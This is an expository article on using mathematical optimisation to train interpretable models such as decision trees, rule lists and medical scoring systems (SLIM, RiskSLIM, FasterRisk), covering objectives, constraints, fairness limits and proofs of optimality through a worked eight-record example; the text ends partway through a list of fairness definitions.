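# Mathematical optimisation and interpretable machine learning: readable objectives, readable constraints and proofs of optimality

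## Learning a model as an optimisation problem

Mathematical optimisation studies how to find the best member of a set of candidates, given a formula that scores each one. Machine learning derives a rule for prediction from recorded examples instead of having a person write it by hand. The two fields overlap heavily because most learning methods look for a rule that scores well on some formula. Interpretable machine learning also requires that a person be able to follow the rule from input to output, as they would a short checklist. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly used optimisation software to search for the best readable rule and, where the computation allows, to prove that no better one exists. Many of them argue that this makes a learned system more transparent than standard training does.

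### The parts of a learning problem

Learning starts from training data, a table of past cases with one record per row. Each record holds features, which are facts known in advance, such as a patient's age, and an outcome to predict. A model is any rule that turns features into a prediction. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's predictions miss the recorded outcomes. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, the share of training records that the model classifies wrongly.

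Eight records are enough to show how the pieces fit. They have three yes/no features, a, b and c, and an outcome y.

| a | b | c | y | Number of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The outcome y is 1 exactly when a and b differ. For example, a and b could be two drugs that each work alone but cancel each other out, with y as recovery. Neither a nor b predicts recovery on its own, because half the patients on drug a recovered, as did half of those not on it, and the same is true of b. Feature c might be a blood test that plays no part in the mechanism, yet it matches the outcome in six of the eight records.

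To pose learning as an optimisation problem, someone has to write down three things. The decision variables are the choices left open. The objective function gives each candidate model one number, which the search tries to make as small as possible. The constraints are conditions that every permitted model must meet. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put most of their field into one template of this kind: minimise the average loss plus a constant times a penalty for being hard to interpret, subject to constraints that serve the same end. For decision trees the penalty is usually a count of leaves, the end points where a tree makes its predictions. On the eight records that gives

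objective = (records classified wrongly ÷ 8) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ, the leaf penalty, is the price of one more leaf. Set λ to 0.05. A tree with a single leaf predicts the same outcome for everybody, gets four records wrong and scores 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55. A tree that splits on c has two leaves and two errors, for 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. A tree that splits on a and then on b has four leaves and no errors, for 0.20, and that is the best score available. Now add a constraint of at most three leaves. The four-leaf tree drops out, no three-leaf tree makes fewer than two errors, and the winner is the tree that looks only at c.

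The decision variables are harder to define, because a solver works on numbers and a tree must first be encoded as numbers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes one formulation with a 0-or-1 variable for each feature at every branching point. A constraint requires exactly one of the variables at each point to equal 1, and the tree splits on the corresponding feature. Optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers is called mixed-integer programming, and it is the usual way to encode choices such as whether to include a feature in a model.

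### Four kinds of readable model

Most work on small tables of meaningful features uses decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems or sparse linear models. Each can be fitted to the eight records.

| Family | A model for the eight records | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | If a = 0: predict 0 when b = 0, and 1 when b = 1. If a = 1: predict 1 when b = 0, and 0 when b = 1. | 0 |
| Rule list | If a = 0 and b = 0, predict 0. Else if a = 1 and b = 1, predict 0. Else predict 1. | 0 |
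| Scoring system | 2 points for c, 1 point for b, −1 point for a. Predict 1 if the total is above 0. | 1 |
| Sparse linear model (at most one feature) | Estimate of y = 0.25 + 0.5 × c. Predict 1 if the estimate is above 0.5. | 2 |

In a tree, every record travels from the top to exactly one leaf, and the leaf predicts the most frequent outcome among the training records that land there. *Mathematical optimization in classification and regression trees* (Carrizosa, Molero-Río and Romero Morales, 2021) illustrates this with a loan decision in which two questions, one about age and one about salary, sort applicants into good and bad payers. A rule list tries its rules in order and stops at the first that applies. A rule set has no order and predicts 1 if any rule applies; "a without b, or b without a" would work for the eight records.

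Scoring systems are common in medicine because a doctor can add up the points without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reprint one that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea. It adds 4 points for an age of 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for at least 40, and subtracts 6 for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A slim woman of 65 with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she goes for a test. Without hypertension she would score −2 and screen negative.

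A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number weights. A sparse linear model can have any weights, but only a few can be nonzero. Both add up separate contributions, so neither can represent a case where a helps when b is absent and hurts when b is present. This is why no weights on a, b and c classify all eight records correctly, and the one error in the table is the fewest a linear rule can make.

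Fitting an ordinary regression and rounding its weights often produces a poor scoring system, as Rudin and colleagues explain. If the fitted weights are 5.3, 6.1 and many small ones such as 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25, rounding sets the small ones to zero, even though together they may have mattered a good deal. SLIM, a method that Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin published in 2016, instead requires whole-number weights during the optimisation itself. As Vidal and Ferry write it, the objective is the 0-1 loss, plus λ times the number of nonzero weights, plus a very small multiple of the weights' total size. The last term only breaks ties. For example, points of 4, 2 and −2 would classify the eight records exactly as 2, 1 and −1 do, so the last term favours 2, 1 and −1.

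These model families are all old. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace regression back more than 200 years and rule-based learning to the 1960s, and criminologists were using scoring systems in the 1920s. The way people search for a good model within each family has changed.

### Exact, greedy and gradient methods

With three yes/no features there are 244 different trees, if no path tests the same feature twice. The count for n features is 1 + n times the square of the count for n − 1, because a tree is either a single leaf or a split on one of the n features with a tree on the remaining features under each branch. Four features give 238,145 trees and five give about 284 billion. A person could score 244 trees by hand, but a hospital's data has too many features for that.

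An exact method finds the best permitted model and proves that it is the best. Most exact methods use branch and bound. They divide the candidate models into groups and compute a lower bound for each group, a value that no model in the group can score below on the objective. If the bound is no lower than the score of a model already found, the method can discard the whole group. A solver that stops early still reports the best model found so far and the lowest score that remains possible. The difference between that model's score and the lowest possible score is the optimality gap, and a gap of zero proves that the model is optimal.

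A greedy method makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revisits it. CART, a greedy method that Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, remains a standard way to grow trees. At each point it picks the split that leaves the resulting groups purest. On the eight records, a split on a or b leaves two groups that are each half ones and half zeros, so neither appears to help. A split on c leaves two groups that each have three records of one class and one of the other. CART therefore starts with c and then needs six leaves to classify every record correctly. At λ = 0.05 this gives an objective of 0.30, although 0.20 was achievable. CART can also fall short on larger data. On Monk 2, a standard test data set, Rudin and colleagues show a CART tree with 16 leaves that classifies 75.74% of the training records correctly, and a tree from the exact method GOSDT with 9 leaves that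 classifies 81.07% correctly. They add that the user of a greedy method cannot tell how large the shortfall is. A poor result may mean that no small tree fits the data, or only that the search missed one that does.

Gradient training, the standard method for neural networks, starts from some setting of the model's parameters and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The 0-1 loss is unsuitable for this because a tiny change in a weight usually changes no predictions, so practitioners minimise a smoother surrogate loss instead. For a linear model with a well-behaved surrogate, gradient training approaches the true minimum of the surrogate, though not necessarily that of the 0-1 loss. For neural networks there is generally no such guarantee. Vidal and Ferry therefore class both gradient training and greedy tree growing as heuristics, methods that tend to work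 well but do not guarantee how close they get to the optimum.

### The argument that optimisation brings transparency

Advocates rarely set the case out step by step, but it rests on four premises.

1. The objective is a written formula, so anyone can read what the developers chose to pursue.
2. The constraints keep the resulting model small or regular enough for a person to read.
3. The solver proves that no permitted model has a better objective.
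4. Together, these let people understand the system and contest what it decides.

Each can be true while the others are false. The objective for the eight records is easy to read, and it counts a missed recovery and a falsely predicted one as equally bad. But the formula doesn't show whether anyone intended to weight the two errors equally.

A constraint on a model's size is a proxy for readability. Rudin and colleagues caution that solutions to their own template "would not necessarily be sufficiently interpretable to use in practice", and that a sparser model is not always easier to understand. Vidal and Ferry report no universal consensus on what makes a model interpretable, but general agreement that trees, rules, scores and regressions are comprehensible when they have few parameters.

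A solver can run out of time before it proves that a model is optimal. Even a completed proof can be of little help if the constraints exclude the right answer. Under the three-leaf limit, which does exclude it, a solver would correctly certify the tree that splits on c, even though that tree gets a quarter of the records wrong and shows nothing of how y is determined.

Whether people can contest a readable, certified model depends on institutions. Outsiders cannot inspect the formula behind COMPAS, a score that many American courts use to predict reoffending, because it is proprietary, and a vendor could keep a three-line rule list just as secret. Rudin and colleagues hold that interpretable models let people decide whether to trust them, and people who can read a model may well decide not to.

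A model can also be readable without being the result of optimisation. Doctors drew up some medical scores from experience alone, without data, an objective or a solver, and their colleagues can read those scores well.

### What "transparent" can refer to

Much of the disagreement over whether optimised models are transparent comes from using that word for three different properties. A specification is readable if an outsider can see the objective, the constraints and the data they apply to. A model is readable if a person can trace how it gets from a given input to its prediction. A search is checked if there is evidence that no permitted model scores better, ideally a certificate of optimality that others can verify without repeating the work. Vidal and Ferry define transparency as the extent to which humans can directly understand a model's structure and prediction process, which covers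 only the second property.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A neural network trained on a one-line objective has a fairly readable specification, but it has millions of parameters, too many for anyone to trace a prediction. A small CART tree is readable but has no proof of optimality. A provably optimal tree with a thousand leaves would be unreadable in practice. The properties are also useful to different people. A regulator who wants to know what a lender was aiming at needs the specification, while an applicant whom the lender turned down needs the model. The certificate is mostly useful to an auditor who suspects that the developers stopped the search too early, or who wants to know whether a simpler model would have scored as well.

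### From a hardness result to working solvers

Mixed-integer programming was already some two decades old, by the account in *Operational Research* (2023), when *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) proved the result in its title. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time as the cases grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Carrizosa and colleagues give this as the reason early research turned to greedy methods such as CART. A few groups tried to optimise whole trees in the 1990s. Solvers kept improving, and in 2015 *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* addressed the problem of choosing the best few features for a linear regression. It argued that regarding mixed-integer optimisation as elegant but practically irrelevant was no longer justified. Exact methods for trees, rule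 lists and scoring systems followed within about five years. *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* (Clautiaux and Ljubić, 2025) describes solvers that find global optima within seconds for problems that were out of reach a decade earlier. In July 2026 Vidal and Ferry's survey extended the programme beyond training, to checking existing models for robustness, fairness and leaks of private data. The 1976 theorem still holds, but it concerns the worst case, and many of the cases people care about have turned out to be easier.

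Estimates of how much faster solvers have become vary widely. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 on the same machine. On mixed-integer problems that both generations could finish within a day, the newer algorithms were about 50 times faster on average. Better hardware contributed a further factor of about 20, for a total of roughly 1,000. Papers on sparse regression cite far larger figures. *Best Subset Selection* cites a speed-up of 580,000 times between 1991 and 2013 from software alone, which combines the gains across twelve successive versions of the solver CPLEX. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites 780,000 times up to 2015, or about 450 billion with hardware included. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a doubling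 in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a benchmark of 1,892 problems, which amounts to a speed-up of nearly 700,000 times.

These numbers cover different years and treat unsolved problems differently, and the second difference can change the result greatly. Koch and colleagues show that their own experiment yields a speed-up of 37 if each run has a one-hour limit and a failure counts as one hour, but 8,125 with a 24-hour limit and a hundredfold penalty for failures. Commercial interest can also distort comparisons. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk updated in March 2026, Mittelmann (2019) recalls that the solver company Gurobi advertised a large lead over its rivals based on 99 selected problems, and apologised before the conference was over.

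A count of problems solved is harder to inflate. MIPLIB 2017, the usual benchmark collection, contains 240 problems. No solver from around 2001 could solve 149 of them, even with a full day on a modern computer, while the solvers of 2020 took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149. In Mittelmann's latest run, the best solver listed solved 219 of the 240 within two hours each. However, the collection draws on many applications, and progress on it does not necessarily mean similar progress on learning problems. For decision trees, Rudin and colleagues judged in 2021 that general-purpose solvers were still less efficient than the best algorithms written only for trees.

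## What a readable objective says and what it leaves out

The first premise was that anyone can read the objective and see what the developers chose to pursue. Scoring systems are a good test of this premise because their objectives are short and most terms refer to something a doctor could discuss, such as a misclassified patient or one more question on a form.

### SLIM term by term

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, the preprint of their SLIM paper, minimise

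(records classified wrongly ÷ N) + C₀ × (number of features used) + ε × (sum of the sizes of the points)

where N is the number of training records. Every feature's points must be a whole number in a fixed range, such as −10 to 10.

The first term is the 0-1 loss, which counts each error once, no matter how far off the score was. The second term adds C₀ for each feature with nonzero points. C₀ plays the same role as the leaf penalty λ for a tree, and it is the most training accuracy that the method will give up to remove one feature. With 1,000 patients and C₀ = 0.01, SLIM drops a feature if doing so causes fewer than ten extra errors.

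The third term only breaks ties if ε is small enough that the term never outweighs an error or a feature. With three features and at most 10 points each, the sizes add up to at most 30. An ε of 0.001 then contributes at most 0.03, which is small enough if C₀ is 0.05. The whole-number requirement is a constraint, not a term, so the solver cannot violate it to gain accuracy.

To count errors, the solver needs a 0-or-1 variable for each record and a constraint that ties the variable to the score:

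M × (error variable) ≥ γ − (score, with its sign flipped for records whose outcome is 0)

Here γ is a small positive margin and M is a number large enough to satisfy the inequality whenever the variable is 1. If the score is on the correct side by at least γ, the right-hand side is zero or less and the variable can be 0. Otherwise the variable has to be 1. Since the solver is minimising, it sets the variable to 0 wherever the constraint allows.

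On the eight records, the system with 2 points for c, 1 for b and −1 for a makes one error with three features, so its objective value is 0.125 + 3C₀, ignoring the tie-breaker. Feature c alone makes two errors and has an objective value of 0.25 + C₀. No pair of features makes fewer than two errors. The three-feature system is therefore best when C₀ is below 0.0625, and c alone is best when C₀ is between 0.0625 and 0.25. Above 0.25, the best system gives everybody the same prediction.

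### A penalty is a price

Trees behave in the same way. Three trees can win on the eight records, depending on λ.

| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Objective | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split on a, then on b | 0 | 4 | 4λ | λ is below 0.125 |
| Split on c | 2 | 2 | 0.25 + 2λ | λ is between 0.125 and 0.25 |
| Same prediction for everybody | 4 | 1 | 0.50 + λ | λ is above 0.25 |

The records don't determine which row is right. If y is recovery, a developer who sets λ to 0.15 accepts two wrong predictions in eight for a tree with two fewer leaves. The solver then correctly proves that the split on c is optimal for that λ, but somebody first had to decide how much accuracy to give up for each leaf removed. Developers often avoid that decision by choosing the model size that predicts best on records held out of training. This is reasonable if accuracy is all they want, but it doesn't show how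 much accuracy a nurse would give up for a tree she can remember.

A reader also has to know the units in which an objective measures errors and tree size. The tree objective in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, normalises the errors and penalises the number of splits, which is one less than the number of leaves. A common way to normalise is to divide by the number of errors made by a model that predicts the most common outcome for everybody, which is four on the eight records. A penalty of 0.2 then selects the four-leaf tree, with an objective value of 0.6, over the split on c, with 0.7. In the table above, the same penalty selects the split on c. Both formulas are readable, but someone who compared only the penalties would think they weighed errors against tree size in the same way.

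The formula also leaves out the reason for wanting fewer features. Vidal and Ferry list several reasons besides readability. Features can be expensive to collect, as in medical diagnostics, and European data protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The right penalty for each feature depends on the reason. If the aim is to save money, an MRI scan should carry a far larger penalty than a question about age, even though each takes up one line on the form.

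SLIM allows a separate penalty for each feature. In Ustun and Rudin's example, a feature whose penalty is 0.02 higher than another's replaces it in the model only if the swap raises training accuracy by more than two percentage points. They also suggest raising a feature's penalty by the share of records in which its value is missing. Anyone with the full list of penalties can see these choices, but not the reasons for them unless the developers write those down separately.

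### Target loss and surrogate loss

When a training method minimises a surrogate loss, the formula a reader sees differs from the quantity people care about. The usual surrogate for yes/no outcomes is the logistic loss, which equals log(1 + e^−m) for each record. The margin m is the score, with its sign flipped for records whose outcome is 0. A positive margin means a correct prediction.

The 0-1 loss and the logistic loss can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model gets nine records right with a margin of 3 and one badly wrong with a margin of −10. Another gets seven right with a margin of 3 and three slightly wrong with a margin of −1. The first model has the lower 0-1 loss, 0.1 against 0.3, but the higher average logistic loss, about 1.04 against 0.43. Training on the logistic loss would therefore select the second model, which makes three times as many errors. A single mistyped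 record can cause this, which is why Ustun and Rudin stress that the 0-1 loss is robust to outliers.

The feature count also has a common surrogate. The lasso, a popular method for sparse regression, penalises the total size of the weights instead of their number. This is much easier to minimise, but it shrinks the weights that stay in the model as well as removing others. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, argue that a penalty strong enough to leave only a handful of features badly distorts their weights, and that rounding those weights to whole numbers then makes the problem worse.

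Surrogates also make some requirements hard to meet. A hospital may require that a screening score raise false alarms for at most 5% of healthy patients. SLIM can impose that limit directly because its error variables count false alarms. A method that optimises only a surrogate has to train many models with different settings and check whether any meets the limit.

The 0-1 loss is harder to optimise than the logistic loss, and a model trained on it gives a yes or no at one fixed threshold, with no estimate of how likely the outcome is. For someone who wants a probability, the logistic loss is a much better match.

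### RiskSLIM and FasterRisk

Ustun and Rudin (2016) designed RiskSLIM for such users in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. RiskSLIM replaces the 0-1 loss with the average logistic loss, keeps the penalty of C₀ per feature and restricts the points to small whole numbers, typically from −5 to 5. It converts a total s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), so totals of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to risks of 50%, 73% and 88%. Minimising the logistic loss brings these risks closer to the rates in the data.

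RiskSLIM's objective is a little harder to read than SLIM's. A C₀ of 0.01 means one patient in a hundred in SLIM but 0.01 units of log-likelihood in RiskSLIM, and few doctors could say whether that is a lot.

It is also harder to minimise, because the logistic loss is curved and mixed-integer solvers work best with straight lines. RiskSLIM approximates the loss with flat planes, called cuts, that never lie above it, so minimising over them gives a lower bound. Earlier algorithms solved a complete whole-number problem after every new cut, and each problem took longer than the last. On an artificial data set with 50,000 records and 20 features, one such algorithm stalled at its 86th round and had only a poor model after six hours. Ustun and Rudin instead add cuts during a single branch-and-bound search. On the same data, their method came within 10% of the best objective in 9 minutes, found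 the optimal score in 234 minutes, and spent the rest of its time closing the optimality gap.

FasterRisk does not prove that its models are optimal. It first builds sparse models with fractional weights, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each size. This assumes that a good model with five features contains a good model with four, which is often true but not always. Next, it swaps single features in and out to collect alternatives with nearly the same loss. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by a range of constants and rounds the results to whole numbers.

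The multipliers matter a good deal because rounding alone can remove a feature. Weights of 0.4 and 1.0 round to 0 and 1, so the first feature disappears. Multiplied by 5, they become exactly 2 and 5. The division by 5 can be built into the table that converts totals into risks, so the user still adds up small whole numbers. In RiskSLIM each extra point multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 2.7, whereas a FasterRisk point can change the odds by much less.

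One of Liu and colleagues' scores estimates the chance that a breast lesion is malignant in patients already referred for biopsy. It gives 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin and 3 for an age of 60 or over, and subtracts 2 for an oval shape and 5 for a circumscribed (sharply defined) margin. A woman of 65 with an oval lesion and neither type of margin scores 3 − 2 = 1, which corresponds to a risk of 42.4%. One more point would raise the risk to 50.0%, so a point here multiplies the odds by only about 1.36.

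For their comparison, Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per model. The table shows the largest model it completed on each data set.

| What the score predicts | Records | Features | Largest model RiskSLIM completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, from a mammogram | 961 | 14 | All sizes tried |
| Poisonous mushroom | 8,124 | 113 | 7 features |
| Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 36 | 4 features |
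| New bank account after a marketing call | 41,188 | 55 | 3 features |
| Arrest within two years of release (COMPAS data) | 6,907 | 134 | 2 features |
| Default on a loan (FICO data) | 10,459 | 1,917 | 1 feature |

On two further data sets, one on spam and one on criminal charges in the Netherlands, RiskSLIM did not complete any models, while FasterRisk always finished within 100 seconds. Ustun and Rudin had reported that RiskSLIM solves many real data sets to optimality in minutes. The later results suggest that this performance depends heavily on the data having few features, and on those features not being close copies of one another.

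FasterRisk also had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM on both training and test records for all six data sets in the table. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Raising RiskSLIM's time limit to an hour did not eliminate the difference.

FasterRisk can outperform RiskSLIM even though only RiskSLIM can prove its models optimal. RiskSLIM's proof covers only scores in which every point has the same fixed effect on the odds, while FasterRisk's multipliers let it use many scores outside that set. Liu and colleagues credit this larger set for the improvement. They also prove a limit on the loss that rounding can add, which shrinks to zero as the weights approach whole numbers. However, they have no such limit for the earlier step of choosing features, so a FasterRisk user cannot tell how much better the best possible score would be.

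### Why greedy trees need a proxy

Tree methods such as CART use a surrogate for another reason. They are greedy, which means they choose each split without considering later ones, and counting errors is a poor way to judge an early split. For example, if 10 of 100 patients relapse, a split might create one group of 50 with no relapses and another group of 50 with all 10. The best prediction for both groups is still "no relapse", so there are 10 errors both before and after the split. But the split is useful because a second one may separate the patients who relapse from the other 40 in their group.

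Gini impurity reflects this progress. For a group in which a share p has the outcome, it is 2p(1 − p), which is zero for a uniform group and highest, at 0.5, for an even mix. All 100 patients together have an impurity of 0.18. After the split, the two groups have impurities of 0 and 0.32, or 0.16 on average, so a greedy method would accept the question. Gini impurity does not help with the eight records, because it is 0.5 before a split on a and 0.5 in both groups after it.

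*Learning Optimal Classification Trees* (2020) describes splitting rules like CART's as intuitive but ad hoc. An exact method doesn't need them because it compares finished trees. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) sets out a formulation in which each record can send one unit of flow from the top of the tree to a leaf, but only if that leaf predicts the record's outcome correctly. The solver chooses splits and predictions to maximise the total flow, which is the number of correct predictions. The written objective is therefore the one that selects the tree, whereas a reader of CART's code learns how it ranks splits but can only guess what the finished tree is best at.

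### Other objectives, other trees

Mixed-integer optimisation also lets developers change the objective without inventing a new algorithm, which *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) describes as one of the method's main attractions. In *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Němeček, Pevný and Marecek use this flexibility to minimise the error rate of a tree's least accurate leaf. A tree can be accurate overall and still contain a leaf that is wrong much of the time, and the rule leading to that leaf is then a misleading explanation for the people it classifies.

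Suppose 100 people took out loans and half repaid, and two decision trees predict who repaid. The first tree has three leaves. Two of them hold 45 and 40 people and make no errors, while the third holds 15 people and gets 5 wrong. The second tree has two leaves of 50 people, with 4 errors in each. The first tree makes fewer errors in total, 5 compared with 8, but its worst leaf is wrong for a third of its people, compared with 8% in each leaf of the second tree. Somebody has to decide whether a lower error rate in the worst leaf justifies three more errors overall.

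This approach can greatly reduce accuracy. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), which takes the same approach, shows a shallow tree of this kind with an overall accuracy below 0.65. Attaching a further model to each leaf brings the accuracy close to that of leading tree-based methods, but the added models need not be readable. A person whose case falls in a leaf then gets a sound general rule and a further step that they may not understand.

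Another option is to leave λ open and use a two-objective method, which returns every tree that no other tree beats on one measure without losing on the other. For errors and leaves on the eight records, these are the three trees in the table above, and people can choose among them after comparing their errors and leaves. Trying many values of λ can miss some of these trees. If the best trees with one, two and three leaves made 4, 3 and 1 errors on eight records, no λ would select the two-leaf tree, even for a user who wanted exactly two leaves. For risk scores, Ustun and Rudin avoid this problem by solving once for each maximum number of features.

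A tree's size can be measured in more than one way. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* mentions work that treats average depth and number of leaves as two objectives. Average depth is roughly how many questions a typical applicant has to answer, while the number of leaves matters more to an auditor who has to read the whole tree.

### When the objective is a poor proxy

A formula can be easy to read and still measure the wrong thing. Ustun and Rudin point out that if 1% of patients have heart attacks, a model that never predicts one is 99% accurate. Among 1,000 patients, that model makes 10 errors. A useful model that catches 8 of the 10 heart attacks but raises 30 false alarms makes 32 errors. The useless model therefore has the lower 0-1 loss, and an exact solver choosing between the two will select it and prove it optimal.

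The usual reply is that people can contest a written proxy. A cardiologist who sees that the formula counts a missed heart attack and a false alarm as equal can object to that choice, and the developers can change it. SLIM lets them cap the error rate among healthy patients at, say, 5%, and give each missed heart attack more weight than all the false alarms together. The useful model raises false alarms for 3% of healthy patients, which is within the cap, and with the new weights it easily beats the useless one. The cardiologist can also object to the 5% cap.

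This reply works best for flaws that are visible in the formula, but some flaws are not. In the COMPAS data that Liu and colleagues used, the outcome column is named "two_year_recid", for recidivism, but they describe the task as predicting arrest within two years of release. Arrest records omit some crimes and include some innocent people. The formulas for the 0-1 loss and the logistic loss don't show this difference, because both treat the recorded labels as correct. To find the problem, a critic needs to know how the data were collected.

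An exact search at least makes faults easier to trace. If a solver has proved a bad tree optimal, the fault must lie in the objective, the constraints or the data, all of which people chose.

### Inferring an objective from decisions

Sometimes nobody has written an objective down. An experienced planner may make good schedules without being able to say what she is trading off. Inverse optimisation starts from such schedules and looks for an objective under which they would be optimal or nearly optimal.

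*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the expert minimises a weighted sum of known quantities and may also follow certain rules. For any guess at the weights, a solver can compute the best available decision and how much worse the expert's decision scores. The method looks for weights that minimise this shortfall over all observed decisions. It proposes weights and solves for the best decision. If that decision scores better than the expert's, the method adds a condition that rules out such weights or records the shortfall, then tries again. A decision receives a reward for each candidate rule it follows, and the size of the fitted reward indicates how strongly the expert keeps to that rule.

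Many objectives can fit the same decisions. If a planner pays $120 for a delivery that takes one hour when she could have paid $100 for one that takes two, an hour is worth at least $20 to her, but it could be worth $21 or $200. If she later refuses to pay an extra $50 to save an hour, the range narrows to between $20 and $50, and any value in it still fits both decisions.

The problem is worse in the eight-record example. The tree that splits on c is optimal when λ is between 0.125 and 0.25, but it is also optimal at λ = 0.05 if trees are limited to three leaves. Someone who sees only the chosen tree therefore can't tell whether the developers had a strong preference for simplicity or a mild one combined with a strict limit on leaves.

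Holani and colleagues show that an analyst who overlooks a rule can misread a planner's goals. They simulated a production planner who maximised total return but never made more than five products at any one facility. Given 500 plans and a set of candidate rules, the method assigned a weight of 48.80 to total return and 1.00 to each of two irrelevant goals. It also strongly rewarded keeping to the five-product limit. Without the candidate rules, it assigned all three goals a weight of 1.00, and an analyst reading those weights would have wrongly concluded that the planner cared about them equally.

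One study used real routes by Amazon delivery drivers, with 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. The drivers tended to finish one group of neighbouring zones before moving to the next, rather than simply minimising travel time. On a score for which lower is better, a model based on distance alone got 0.0633. Adjusting the travel cost between each pair of zones lowered the score to 0.0571. Keeping the original distances and adding rules that rewarded staying within a group gave 0.0573. These two models describe the drivers' preferences very differently, but they predicted the routes about equally well. Combining the two approaches gave 0.0533.

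Comparing the predicted routes with the drivers' own helped to separate the two accounts. Without the grouping rules, the predicted routes crossed between groups 11% to 18% more often than the drivers did. With the rules, they crossed 2% to 6% less often, which is evidence that drivers do think in terms of groups. However, the researchers built the candidate rules from the zone codes, and the method can only weigh motives that someone has listed. If drivers also avoided a street with nowhere to park, the method would have had to represent that as a higher travel cost between zones.

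## Constraints that keep a model readable, and whether people can read the result

The second premise was that constraints keep a model small or regular enough for a person to read. A solver can easily limit a tree to eight leaves, but this does not guarantee that people will understand it. Researchers have assumed that they will much more often than they have tested it.

### Limits and penalties

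Developers can write many requirements either as a penalty or as a hard constraint. *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (2019) uses a penalty, minimising the error rate plus λ times a measure of discrimination. Suppose the measure is the gap between men's and women's approval rates and λ is 0.5. A tree that approves men 15 percentage points more often than women then has a penalty of 0.075, and it still scores better than a tree with no gap if its error rate is more than 7.5 points lower. A hard limit of 5 points on the gap would exclude that tree however accurate it was.

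The limit is easier to read than a penalty because it shows how large a gap the developers allowed. With a penalty, nobody can see the size of the gap until the tree is finished. But a strict limit may leave almost no models to choose from, while a penalty always leaves a sensible range. *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) lists this as an unsolved problem, because strict fairness constraints sometimes produce degenerate trees.

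### The main kinds of constraint

In the table, z is 1 if a feature is in the model and 0 if not, w is the feature's weight or points, and s is 1 if a tree splits on the feature at a given branching point.

| Constraint | Written out |
|---|---|
| At most five features | Sum of all z ≤ 5, with −10z ≤ w ≤ 10z for each feature |
| At most eight leaves | Number of leaves ≤ 8 |
| Whole-number points | Each w is one of −10, −9, …, 9, 10 |
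| Monotonicity | Score with more debt ≤ score with less debt, all else equal |
| Forbidden feature | s = 0 for that feature at every branching point |
| Jointly forbidden features | (s for one feature) + (s for the other) ≤ 1 for any two points on the same branch |
| Fairness limit | −δ ≤ (rate in group 1) − (rate in group 2) ≤ δ |

The second inequality in the first row forces a feature's weight to zero when the feature is out of the model. Without it, the solver could set z to 0 and use the feature anyway.

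Trees often have a depth limit instead of a leaf limit. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) caps trees at a depth of six, so any one applicant faces at most six questions, though the whole tree can contain up to 63.

Monotonicity is simple to impose on a linear credit score, where it only requires that the weight on debt be zero or negative. It is harder to impose on a tree because debt may appear at several points in combination with other features, so the solver has to compare leaves in pairs. If two applicants who differ only in debt can land in different leaves, the leaf for the one with more debt must not have the better prediction. This guarantees that paying off a loan will never lower an applicant's score, and she can rely on that without reading the tree.

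A ban on particular features is the easiest constraint for outsiders to check. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) checks the features used in published research. Studies that use decision trees often list their exact predictors, which can be matched with the categories of data that the law regulates. A constraint can also ban a combination of features. The survey *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees* gives the example of two variables that should not appear in the same branch. A hospital, for instance, might allow age and postcode separately but not together, because the combination could identify individual patients.

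Removing a protected feature does not guarantee equal treatment. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, point out that other features, such as a ZIP code, may be closely correlated with race. Removal creates a disparity on the eight records if b marks a protected group instead of a drug. Half of each group recovers, and the tree that splits on a and then b predicts recovery for half of each group. If b is forbidden, the best tree splits on c and predicts recovery for three of the four patients outside the protected group but only one of the four inside it.

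### Fairness limits

A fairness limit restricts such a gap directly, but someone has to choose which rates to compare. Jo and colleagues write constraints for five definitions:

- Statistical parity compares the share of each group that gets a positive prediction.
- Conditional statistical parity makes the same comparison among people who match on a legitimate factor, such as the number of prior crimes.
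- Predictive equality compares false positive rates.
- Equal opportunity compares true positive rates.
- Equalized odds compares both kinds of error rate.

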